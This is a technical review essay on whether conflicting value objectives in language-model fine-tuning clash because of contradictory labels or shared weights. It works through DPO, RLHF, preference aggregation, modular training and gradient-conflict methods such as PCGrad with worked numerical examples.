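# Do conflicting values interfere inside a model's weights, and does modular training help?

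## Values, fine-tuning and the ways training goals can clash

After a language model's main training, developers shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the answers they want. When the examples come from people with different values, the finished model often serves some of those people badly. One explanation is that the model stores every value in the same set of numbers, so teaching it one value can damage another. If so, separate modules for separate values ought to help. The other explanation is that the examples give opposite answers to the same question, so no change to the model's internal structure will make one answer fit both.

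*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) includes a collection of dilemmas about honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager finds out that a younger sibling keeps lying about having done their homework. The sibling's grades are slipping, and the sibling admits to struggling and dreads trouble at home. The teenager must decide whether to tell the parents or keep the secret and give the sibling a chance to improve. The paper defines an ethical stance as an ordering of principles, and the dilemma has a correct answer only relative to a stance. The teenager should tell the parents if honesty ranks above autonomy, and keep the secret if the order is reversed.

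An honesty dataset and an autonomy dataset could contain identical stories but opposite answer keys. Each would give the model a *value objective*, a training goal that rewards answers fitting one value, one ranking of values or one group's norms.

### How a model picks up a value

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A training step moves all the parameters a small distance against the gradient, and many steps bring the loss down. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from a model that has already been trained.

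*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this later training into three types: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions; preference fine-tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning is the natural way to teach values because it trains the model on people's judgements that one answer is better than another. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair, which contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the honesty dataset, the preferred answer to the sibling story is "tell" and the rejected one is "keep the secret". The autonomy dataset reverses them.

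The older recipe first trains a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises

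$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps these two probabilities closer together. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two answers wrongly.

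Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that developers add to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 12,288 rows and columns, the size *LoRA* gives for GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter trains about 98,000 numbers, compared with 151 million in full fine-tuning. Developers can switch adapters by subtracting one product and adding another. A developer can therefore train one adapter on the honesty dataset and another on the autonomy dataset, and the two will share the base model but none of the newly trained weights.

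### Three ways for a model to be plural

Whether the two datasets clash depends on what the developer wants from the finished model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three targets.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinion that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A good reply about the sibling would set out the case for telling and the case for silence, so the content of the two datasets is complementary. Their format still clashes, because training on a preference pair makes the rejected answer less likely, and the honesty dataset rejects the half of the reply that the autonomy dataset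 supplies. A developer with this target should probably rewrite the data before changing the architecture. The known danger is false balance, which can arise if the range of reasonable answers is badly chosen.

A *steerable* model receives a question together with an attribute that the user or developer specifies, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and its answer should follow from that attribute. Supplying the attribute is called *conditioning*, and it can take the form of a sentence in the prompt, a user profile or a vector of weights. Conditioning removes the contradiction between opposed values, because "the sibling lies, and honesty comes first" and "the sibling lies, and autonomy comes first" are different questions. Agarwal and Choudhury leave the attribute out of the prompt when they test their fine-tuned models. If two opposed datasets in that form were pooled, they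 would contradict each other on every story, but adding a sentence to each story to state the attribute would remove the contradiction. Steerability has drawbacks too, since someone must decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones ("answer as a Japanese person would") invite stereotypes.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60 percent of people would tell the parents, it should say "tell" 60 percent of the time. The model has to learn this split, so contradictory labels are not a defect. Sorensen and colleagues point out that ordinary next-word training encourages models to be distributional, because it rewards them for matching the frequencies in their data.

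DPO behaves differently, because it can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60 percent of the pairs favour telling, the starting model is indifferent, and the model can fit the data exactly. The loss is lowest when the quantity inside $\sigma$ equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Agarwal and Choudhury use, the odds of "tell" become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, even though nothing has gone wrong in the weights. Rafailov and colleagues might not object, since they remark that a model should know of a misconception half the public holds without asserting it in half its answers. But the result is a failure if the model is meant to reproduce the 60/40 split.

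*Modular Pluralism* (2024) pairs a large model with smaller community models, each fine-tuned on text from one community. It uses the same community models for every target and changes only how their comments are combined. For the Overton target, the large model summarises all the comments. For the steerable target, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute. For the distributional target, it computes a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment and averages them, using weights such as each community's share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the Overton and distributional targets may conflict, so a developer can't count on meeting all three at once.

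### Four things called conflict

Suppose a developer pools the two datasets without stance labels and trains one set of weights on everything, which is called *joint training*. Suppose also that the resulting model does worse on the honesty questions than a model trained on the honesty dataset alone. This shortfall is called *negative transfer*. The term doesn't specify a cause, and the literature uses "conflict" and "interference" for several quite different ones.

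A model that says "tell" with probability $q$ agrees with the honesty key a share $q$ of the time and with the autonomy key a share $1-q$, so at any $q$, raising one score lowers the other. Outcomes like these, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, make up the *Pareto front*. Over a whole test set, a model can also land inside the front, where one score could rise without lowering the other. Shared weights can explain only that gap. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a training method designed to reach a point from which no objective can improve without harming another. A better optimiser can't determine which point on the front to prefer, because that is a question about values.

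Contradictory labels are the simplest cause of interference. In this case, called *objective conflict*, the two value objectives reward different answers to the same input. With equal numbers of opposed DPO pairs, the average loss cannot fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large the model is. If contradictory labels cause the damage, it should appear only on the disputed questions. More parameters or better optimisation should not remove it, but stating the desired stance in the input should.

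Using separate models would also seem to resolve the conflict between values, but someone then has to choose which model answers, and that choice is a form of conditioning, like giving a shared model a label. If separate models outperform a shared model that gets no label, that is therefore little evidence about whether the values interfere in the weights. A fair test compares a pair of adapters with a shared model that receives the same label.

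The other causes are all forms of *parameter interference*. Learning or adding one objective worsens performance on another because both use the same weights, even though one model could in principle satisfy both.

The best-known kind of clash between training goals is opposed gradients. As *Recon* (2023) explains, a small step of size $\alpha$ against objective $i$'s gradient changes objective $j$'s loss by roughly $-\alpha\, g_i \cdot g_j$. The loss of $j$ therefore rises when $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, which is when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is negative. This is called *gradient conflict*. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) reads cosines near −1 as opposition, near 0 as unrelated directions and near +1 as agreement.

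On the sibling question, the cosine between the two gradients is exactly −1 in any model, because the two pairs are the same pair with the labels swapped. Measuring it there adds nothing to what the labels already show. The measurement is informative when one model could satisfy both objectives but the gradients still oppose each other.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study cases where training on a combined score improves some objectives while degrading others. They prove that a small step on the combined score raises an objective if that objective's reward has positive covariance with the score across the answers the model currently produces, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Suppose the dilemma has a third answer, helping the sibling tell the parents themselves, which fully satisfies both values. The model gives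 this answer only 2 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between telling and silence. If the combined score weights autonomy at 0.7 and honesty at 0.3, the covariance for honesty is about −0.09. The next step therefore makes the model less honest, even though the third answer has the highest combined score.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that gradient conflict is not harmful in itself, since averaging the gradients still reduces the total loss. They expect damage when conflict coincides with both a large difference in gradient size, which lets one task dominate the average, and high curvature, where the slope changes so quickly that a step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other more than the gradients suggested. If this is the cause, negative cosines should accompany the drop in performance, even on questions where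 the answer keys are compatible. Removing the opposing part of each gradient, as Yu and colleagues propose, should then restore performance without changing the labels. A cosine near zero doesn't fully rule out interference in the shared weights. Bhandari and colleagues list other possible causes: a mismatch between the two sets of prompts, a much stronger training signal from one objective, and indirect drift of the parameters.

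Values can compete for a network's capacity even when they don't conflict. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which tasks occupy entirely separate directions, and the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its task's frequency times the amount of the task it explains. Suppose the honesty data make up 95 percent of training and the autonomy data 5 percent, and that within each, successive features explain 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The honesty features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the best autonomy feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only honesty features, while a network with room for five also learns the best autonomy feature.

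On this account, the rarer or more complicated value should do worse, the common one should be barely affected, and the loss should shrink as the model gets wider. Width should also weaken gradient conflict between compatible objectives, because the common task's gradient fades once the network has learned that task. Width would not change the −1 on the sibling question. LoRA complicates the test a little because a low rank limits what the adapter can learn, so a value could lack capacity even in a very large model.

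Merging models after training can make their weights clash. A *task vector* is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model. *Merging* combines separately fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, for instance by averaging their task vectors and adding the result to the base. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the textbook account of two problems with this: small, redundant changes that add noise, and sign conflicts, where two vectors push the same parameter in opposite directions.

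Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure interference as the variance of the task vectors at each parameter. If honesty training moved a weight by +0.02 and autonomy training moved it by −0.02, averaging the two changes gives zero and both are lost, which they call cancellation. In what they call dispersion, only one kind of training moved the weight, so the average keeps half of a change that may carry knowledge only one of the models has.

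If merging causes the loss in performance, each model should do well alone and the merged model should do badly, while a model trained jointly on the same data should avoid the loss. Merging should also harm skills that don't compete, such as mathematics and coding. Results are harder to interpret when the values are opposed. Training on opposite answers to the same questions might produce task vectors that are partly opposite too, so their cancellation in the merged weights would only reflect the contradictory labels.

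## Opposite answers to the same question

Suppose 70 percent of the labels on the sibling story say "tell", 30 percent say "keep the secret", and nothing in the data shows who gave which. A model trained on them sees one input with two answers. If it gives "tell" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, at about 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It rises to 0.693 if the model is less confident, at $q = 0.5$, and to 0.765 if it is more confident, at $q = 0.9$. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or structure, so a bigger network can approach 0.611 but can't get below it.

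A model at this floor has learned the split exactly but still can't agree with everyone. If it always gives the most likely answer, it agrees with the whole majority and none of the minority. If it samples from its probabilities, it agrees with the minority 30 percent of the time, but overall agreement drops from 70 percent to 58 percent.

Replacing the network with two modules does not lower the minimum loss. One module always answers "tell", the other always answers "keep the secret", and a router weights them. The router's only input is the story, which is the same whoever is asking, so it has to use the same weights for everyone. If the "tell" module has weight $w$, the combined probability of "tell" is $w$ and the loss is $L(w)$, which is lowest at $w = 0.7$, where it is again 0.611.

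If the input also includes the asker's group and each group is unanimous, the floor drops to zero for both the single network and the modules. A label that names the right group only 90 percent of the time still lowers the floor to about 0.295. Disagreement within a group would keep the floor above zero even with a perfect label.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, ran an experiment close to modules without a label. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. One classifier learned from the majority label and another from the split among the annotators' labels. A third had a shared body and a separate output head for each of 106 annotators, and it averaged the heads at test time. On disputed posts, 29 to 31 percent of each classifier's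 predictions matched a minority annotator, so the separate heads made almost no difference.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, in how people annotate. But they acknowledge that averaging the heads discards the annotator's identity just when it would be useful, so their result supports a narrower conclusion. Scoring each head against its own annotator would show whether the heads had learned anything that averaging removed.

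### When training exaggerates the majority

Some of the minority's loss is avoidable. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes *preference collapse*, in which a model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method that trains a language model using a reward model. Even if the reward model reflects a 51/49 split perfectly, maximising its score without any penalty makes the language model choose the majority answer every time.

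The usual penalty for straying from the starting model softens the collapse but adds a bias of its own. With that penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For a 70/30 split, the reward gap is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. If $\beta = 1$ and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model reproduces the 70/30 split. If the starting model instead gives silence a 90 percent probability, the trained model outputs "tell" only 21 percent of the time. If the starting probabilities are equal but $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the majority answer almost every time, as the DPO-trained model did with the 60/40 split.

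Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over several answers. The change cut the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B. A perfect version would return the model to 70/30, and so to the floor of 0.611.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they apply or the day of the week. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so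 the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly helps most users but badly hurts the few who need the money.

They prove that standard reward learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another one. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any scores. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores satisfy, for every answer $a$,

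$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number in the data. The left side rises with $r_a$, so an answer with more wins overall must have a higher score.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

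| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red has the highest total, but three of the five people prefer blue to red, so blue would have won if nobody had been asked about green. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these comparisons gives red 0, blue about −0.31 and green about −1.55. The fitted model predicts that 58 percent of people would choose red over blue, but the real share is 40 percent.

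Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the outcome counterintuitive and argue for maximal lotteries, a voting rule that would pick blue here. I'm less sure red is the wrong answer, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Either way, the model gives everyone the same colour.

The Borda count is also open to manipulation. If the three who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 4 and blue would win with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns of this:

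 people who understand the aggregation rule can shape the result through the labels they give and the comparisons they supply. That survey, from 2026, also expects "minority erasure", where averaging smooths away rare but important preferences.

The winner also depends on which answers the developer compares. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows the Borda count, and that its ranking can shift with the mix of answers in the dataset even with unlimited data. They estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could reorder the options on 306 questions and change the top option on 136.

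In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, but medium narrowly has the highest Borda count, so DPO favours a length that nobody strongly wants. The result resembles mean collapse, in which a model trained on the preferences of opposed groups learns an average answer that fits none of them well.

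Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to maximise the average reward across people, which might seem a better goal. Suppose reading about the Pell Grant lowers the reward by 1 unit for 80 percent of students and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grant then raises the average by 1.2 units. If the 20 percent gained only 2 units, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. But if all students choose what is better for them, 80 percent of comparisons go against the grant in both cases, so the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the average from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people whose choices are partly random.

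Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. At $\beta = 10$, the distortion is therefore at least about five. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $\beta$, and it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the model must stay close to its starting point. Nash learning, a training method that corresponds to maximal lotteries, stays at about $\beta/2$. A better aggregation rule can therefore remove some of the loss, but the rest comes from missing information about people's utilities.

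Shirali and colleagues find that even modest information about annotators helps. Knowing that two labels came from the same person is enough to partly correct DPO. They also ran experiments with three simulated user types, who wanted long, short and medium-length text, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B each time. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 percent of test cases. When they sampled labels from all three types and kept only those on which the types agreed, agreement with the true average rose to 93.9 percent. The same change raised agreement for DPO from 67.4 to 71.7 percent.

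### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a related limit for groups of unequal size. Training on pooled labels fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. For a group $u$ with share $\eta(u)$, the distance between the pooled reward parameters and the group's own is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

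Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from the others', and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Another theorem extends the gap to the finished language model. Both results apply to a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer. A single network that also received the group as an input could represent a different reward for each group.

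In their experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. These are the reward model's accuracies on each group's preferences:

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

From the first row to the last, the majority gained about 5 points and the minority lost 28. If the two groups had given opposite labels to every test pair, one group's gain would have equalled the other's loss. Opposed labels therefore don't fully explain the minority's loss, and the shrinking amount of minority data may have contributed.

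The remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF* first recovers the hidden context. The algorithm tracks which annotator gave each label, assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the reward models and repeats. It then trains one language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. On 50 test prompts, this model beat the base model 57.5 percent of the time by the majority's standard and 60 percent by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward from 10:1 data beat it 55 and 45 percent of the time, respectively.

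Both groups can gain in this test because both may prefer the new answers to the base model's. The rule would help less on the sibling question, where the only two answers available are opposed. With equal stakes, the model would answer "tell" half the time, which treats the groups equally but raises the loss to 0.693.

### How much people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual annotators' choices in two preference datasets. Annotators diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

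Much of this disagreement had little to do with moral or political values. Response length played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2, and vague prompts played a part in about a fifth. Only about 5 percent were about whether the model should comply or refuse, although another 20 percent in MultiPref were about how to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they tested scored divided pairs much like agreed ones, strongly favouring one answer even after training on every individual label. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. That claim is too strong in principle, because a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model would score an evenly split pair as a tie. But a tie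 could mean either that people are divided or that they don't care. Using models that predict a range of scores for each answer, Zhang and colleagues improved the separation of divided from agreed pairs by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference, so annotators may sometimes disagree without holding opposed values. Random labels raise the lowest loss a model can reach, as opposed values do, but adding a group label can't remove the loss that random labels cause. In HateXplain, annotators who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words as their reason, which suggests that they had different thresholds for hatred rather than that they read carelessly. With three annotators per post, though, Muhumuza and colleagues can't rule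 out noise.

Annotators can also disagree because the criterion is unstated. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00 percent when they judged helpfulness alone, and 66.53 percent when they judged safety alone. Naming the value therefore removed part of the disagreement, but annotators still disagreed on around a third of the judgements.

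Forcing people to choose one answer can make them look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many of three answers as they liked. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two of the three people judging them. A reward based on a single winner would discard the other accepted answers.

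The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so independently at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have passed the same test. Stronger evidence is that in 70 percent of individual judgements, the participant accepted more than one answer. If these participants had been forced to choose one, some of their choices would have contradicted each other even though they found the same answers acceptable.

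### Flipped labels and different prompts

Only some of the datasets that researchers use to study conflicting values contain contradictions, where the same pair of answers has opposite labels. In others, the labels for each value come from different prompts, so no input has opposite labels.

For *BeaverTails* (2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), annotators ranked the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the answer ranked higher for helpfulness can be ranked lower for harmlessness. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset instead takes its helpfulness half from open-ended conversations and its harmlessness half from attempts to provoke harmful replies, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

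Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted how often the labels for different objectives disagreed. Their figures appear here beside the rates of disagreement between people:

| Dataset | What the labels compare | Items with opposed labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Two values on the same answers | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Two values on the same answers | Present; rate not given |
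| HelpSteer | Three to five qualities of the same answers | 12–18% |
| MultiPref | Several people on the same answers | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | Several people on the same answers | 24% |
| HateXplain | Three people on the same post | 49% |
| HH-RLHF | Two values on different prompts | None by design |

Li and colleagues also built equal-sized training sets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the pairs had flipped labels. As the share rose, the Pareto front fell for both training methods. One method trains a separate model for each objective and then merges them. At 90 percent, its results came close to those of the model before preference training, so separate training had not protected the values once the weights were combined. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of conflict, because pairs on which both objectives agree also give each objective useful training data.

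A flipped label shows only that the values conflict over two particular answers. A third answer might satisfy both values, such as helping the sibling tell the parents themselves. Li and colleagues had their models write such answers, kept the ones that scored better on every objective, and trained on those instead. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 over the baselines. The 54 percent figure may therefore overstate how often helpfulness and harmlessness are incompatible.

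In HH-RLHF, the prompt often shows which value matters, since a request for something dangerous rarely looks like an ordinary question. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the dataset and on both together, then tested the models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Helpfulness accuracy | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak |
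|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmless half | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the combined model's weakness to hidden context, meaning that its input omits which criterion the annotators used. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4 percent, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2 percent, and needed no labels for the two criteria.

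Jailbreaks disguise the cue that separates the two halves, so hidden context is a plausible explanation for the 25.1 percent. It is a weaker explanation for the drop in helpfulness accuracy from 72.6 to 68.2 percent, because those test prompts were ordinary requests and the harmlessness data didn't give opposite answers to them. That drop could come from sharing the weights.

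## Gradient conflict and negative transfer in joint training

The drop in helpfulness accuracy after joint training on HH-RLHF is a case of negative transfer, and researchers often blame such drops on gradient conflict. If they are right, a better training algorithm could recover the lost accuracy without separate modules. The general tests of this idea all use ordinary tasks, such as translation, image recognition and question answering, which rarely require opposite answers to the same input.

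### The geometry of a conflict

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of objectives A and B with respect to the weights they share. Their cosine is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

The gradients conflict when their cosine is negative, meaning the angle $\varphi$ between them is more than 90 degrees. Small steps that lower A's loss make up half of the possible directions, and so do those that lower B's loss. These halves overlap unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so even when the gradients conflict, some small step nearly always lowers both losses.

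Take a model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the losses

$$L_A = (x-1)^2 + y^2, \qquad L_B = (x+1)^2 + (y-1)^2$$

A's loss is lowest at $(1, 0)$ and B's at $(-1, 1)$. Training starts at the origin, where $L_A = 1$ and $L_B = 2$. The gradients there are $g_A = (-2, 0)$ and $g_B = (2, -2)$. Their dot product is −4 and their lengths are 2 and 2.83, so the cosine is −0.71 and the angle between them is 135 degrees.

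Plain joint training adds the gradients, which gives $(0, -2)$, and steps in the opposite direction. A step size of 0.1 moves the model to $(0, 0.2)$. B's loss falls to 1.64, but A's rises to 1.04.

PCGrad, the gradient surgery that Yu and colleagues proposed, changes the gradients before adding them:

1. Compute each objective's gradient separately, and take their dot product. If it isn't negative, leave both gradients alone.
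2. If it is negative, remove from $g_A$ the part that points against $g_B$: 
$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B = (-2,0) + \tfrac{4}{8}(2,-2) = (-1,-1)$$
3. Do the same to $g_B$, using the original $g_A$: 
$$g_B' = (2,-2) + \tfrac{4}{4}(-2,0) = (0,-2)$$
4. Add the two results, which gives $(-1, -3)$, and move against the sum.

The same step size now takes the model to $(0.1, 0.3)$, and both losses fall, to $L_A = 0.90$ and $L_B = 1.70$. With more than two objectives, PCGrad repeats the projection for every conflicting pair, in random order.

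The new update equals $2g_A + 1.5g_B$, so the surgery has only changed each objective's weight. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that, in general, each PCGrad step is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by some factor of at least one.

Two other methods weight the gradients differently. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. At the origin the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is $(-0.4, -0.8)$. A step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives while keeping the update within a set distance of the ordinary average gradient. That distance is a fraction $c$ of the average gradient's length. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized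 Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses $c = 0.5$, which here gives an update of $(-0.5, -1)$, in the same direction as MGDA's.

If each method continues from the origin in very small steps, training ends at these points:

| Method | End point | $L_A$ | $L_B$ | Weight on A that gives the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
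| PCGrad | (0.17, 0.41) | 0.86 | 1.72 | 0.59 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| CAGrad | (0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

All these points lie on the Pareto front, which is the straight line between A's optimum and B's. PCGrad and MGDA favour A and the other two methods treat the objectives equally, but no method beats another on both losses. The last column gives the weight $w$ for which ordinary training on $wL_A + (1-w)L_B$ would reach the same point.

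### Opposition at the end of training

At $(0, 0.5)$, where the plain sum is lowest, the gradients are exact opposites, $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. When training on the sum of any two losses settles, the summed gradient is zero, so the two gradients must either both be zero or cancel each other exactly. If they cancel, no small step helps both objectives, so opposing gradients at the end of training reflect a true trade-off.

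Gradient surgery can't resolve a conflict between two tasks whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The projection removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, which here is the whole gradient, so the update is zero. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad with two tasks stops wherever the cosine similarity between the gradients is −1, even if the summed loss could still fall.

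On the sibling question, the cosine between the honesty and autonomy gradients is −1 from the first step. So if training used only that question, with each objective supplying a different answer, PCGrad would leave the model at whatever probability it started with. Ordinary training with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would bring it to a 70/30 split.

A real trade-off in one model may come from limited capacity rather than a conflict between values, and a larger network might be able to learn both objectives. The cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients doesn't distinguish limited capacity from contradictory labels.

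Opposing gradients earlier in training are much weaker evidence that two objectives are incompatible. The losses $(x+2y)^2$ and $(2x+y)^2$ are both zero at the origin, so one model can satisfy both perfectly. At the point $(1, -1)$, their gradients are $(-2, -4)$ and $(4, 2)$, with a cosine of −0.8, a stronger conflict than the −0.71 in the first example. Yet plain gradient descent on the sum moves straight toward the origin, and a step of size 0.1 lowers both losses from 1 to 0.64. Descent resolves the conflict without gradient surgery because the two gradients are equally large and their opposing parts cancel.

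### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero between two objectives' gradients doesn't by itself rule out interference, although researchers sometimes read it as a sign that there is none. Suppose one direction lies along the first axis and the other is a random vector of length 1 with $d$ coordinates. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

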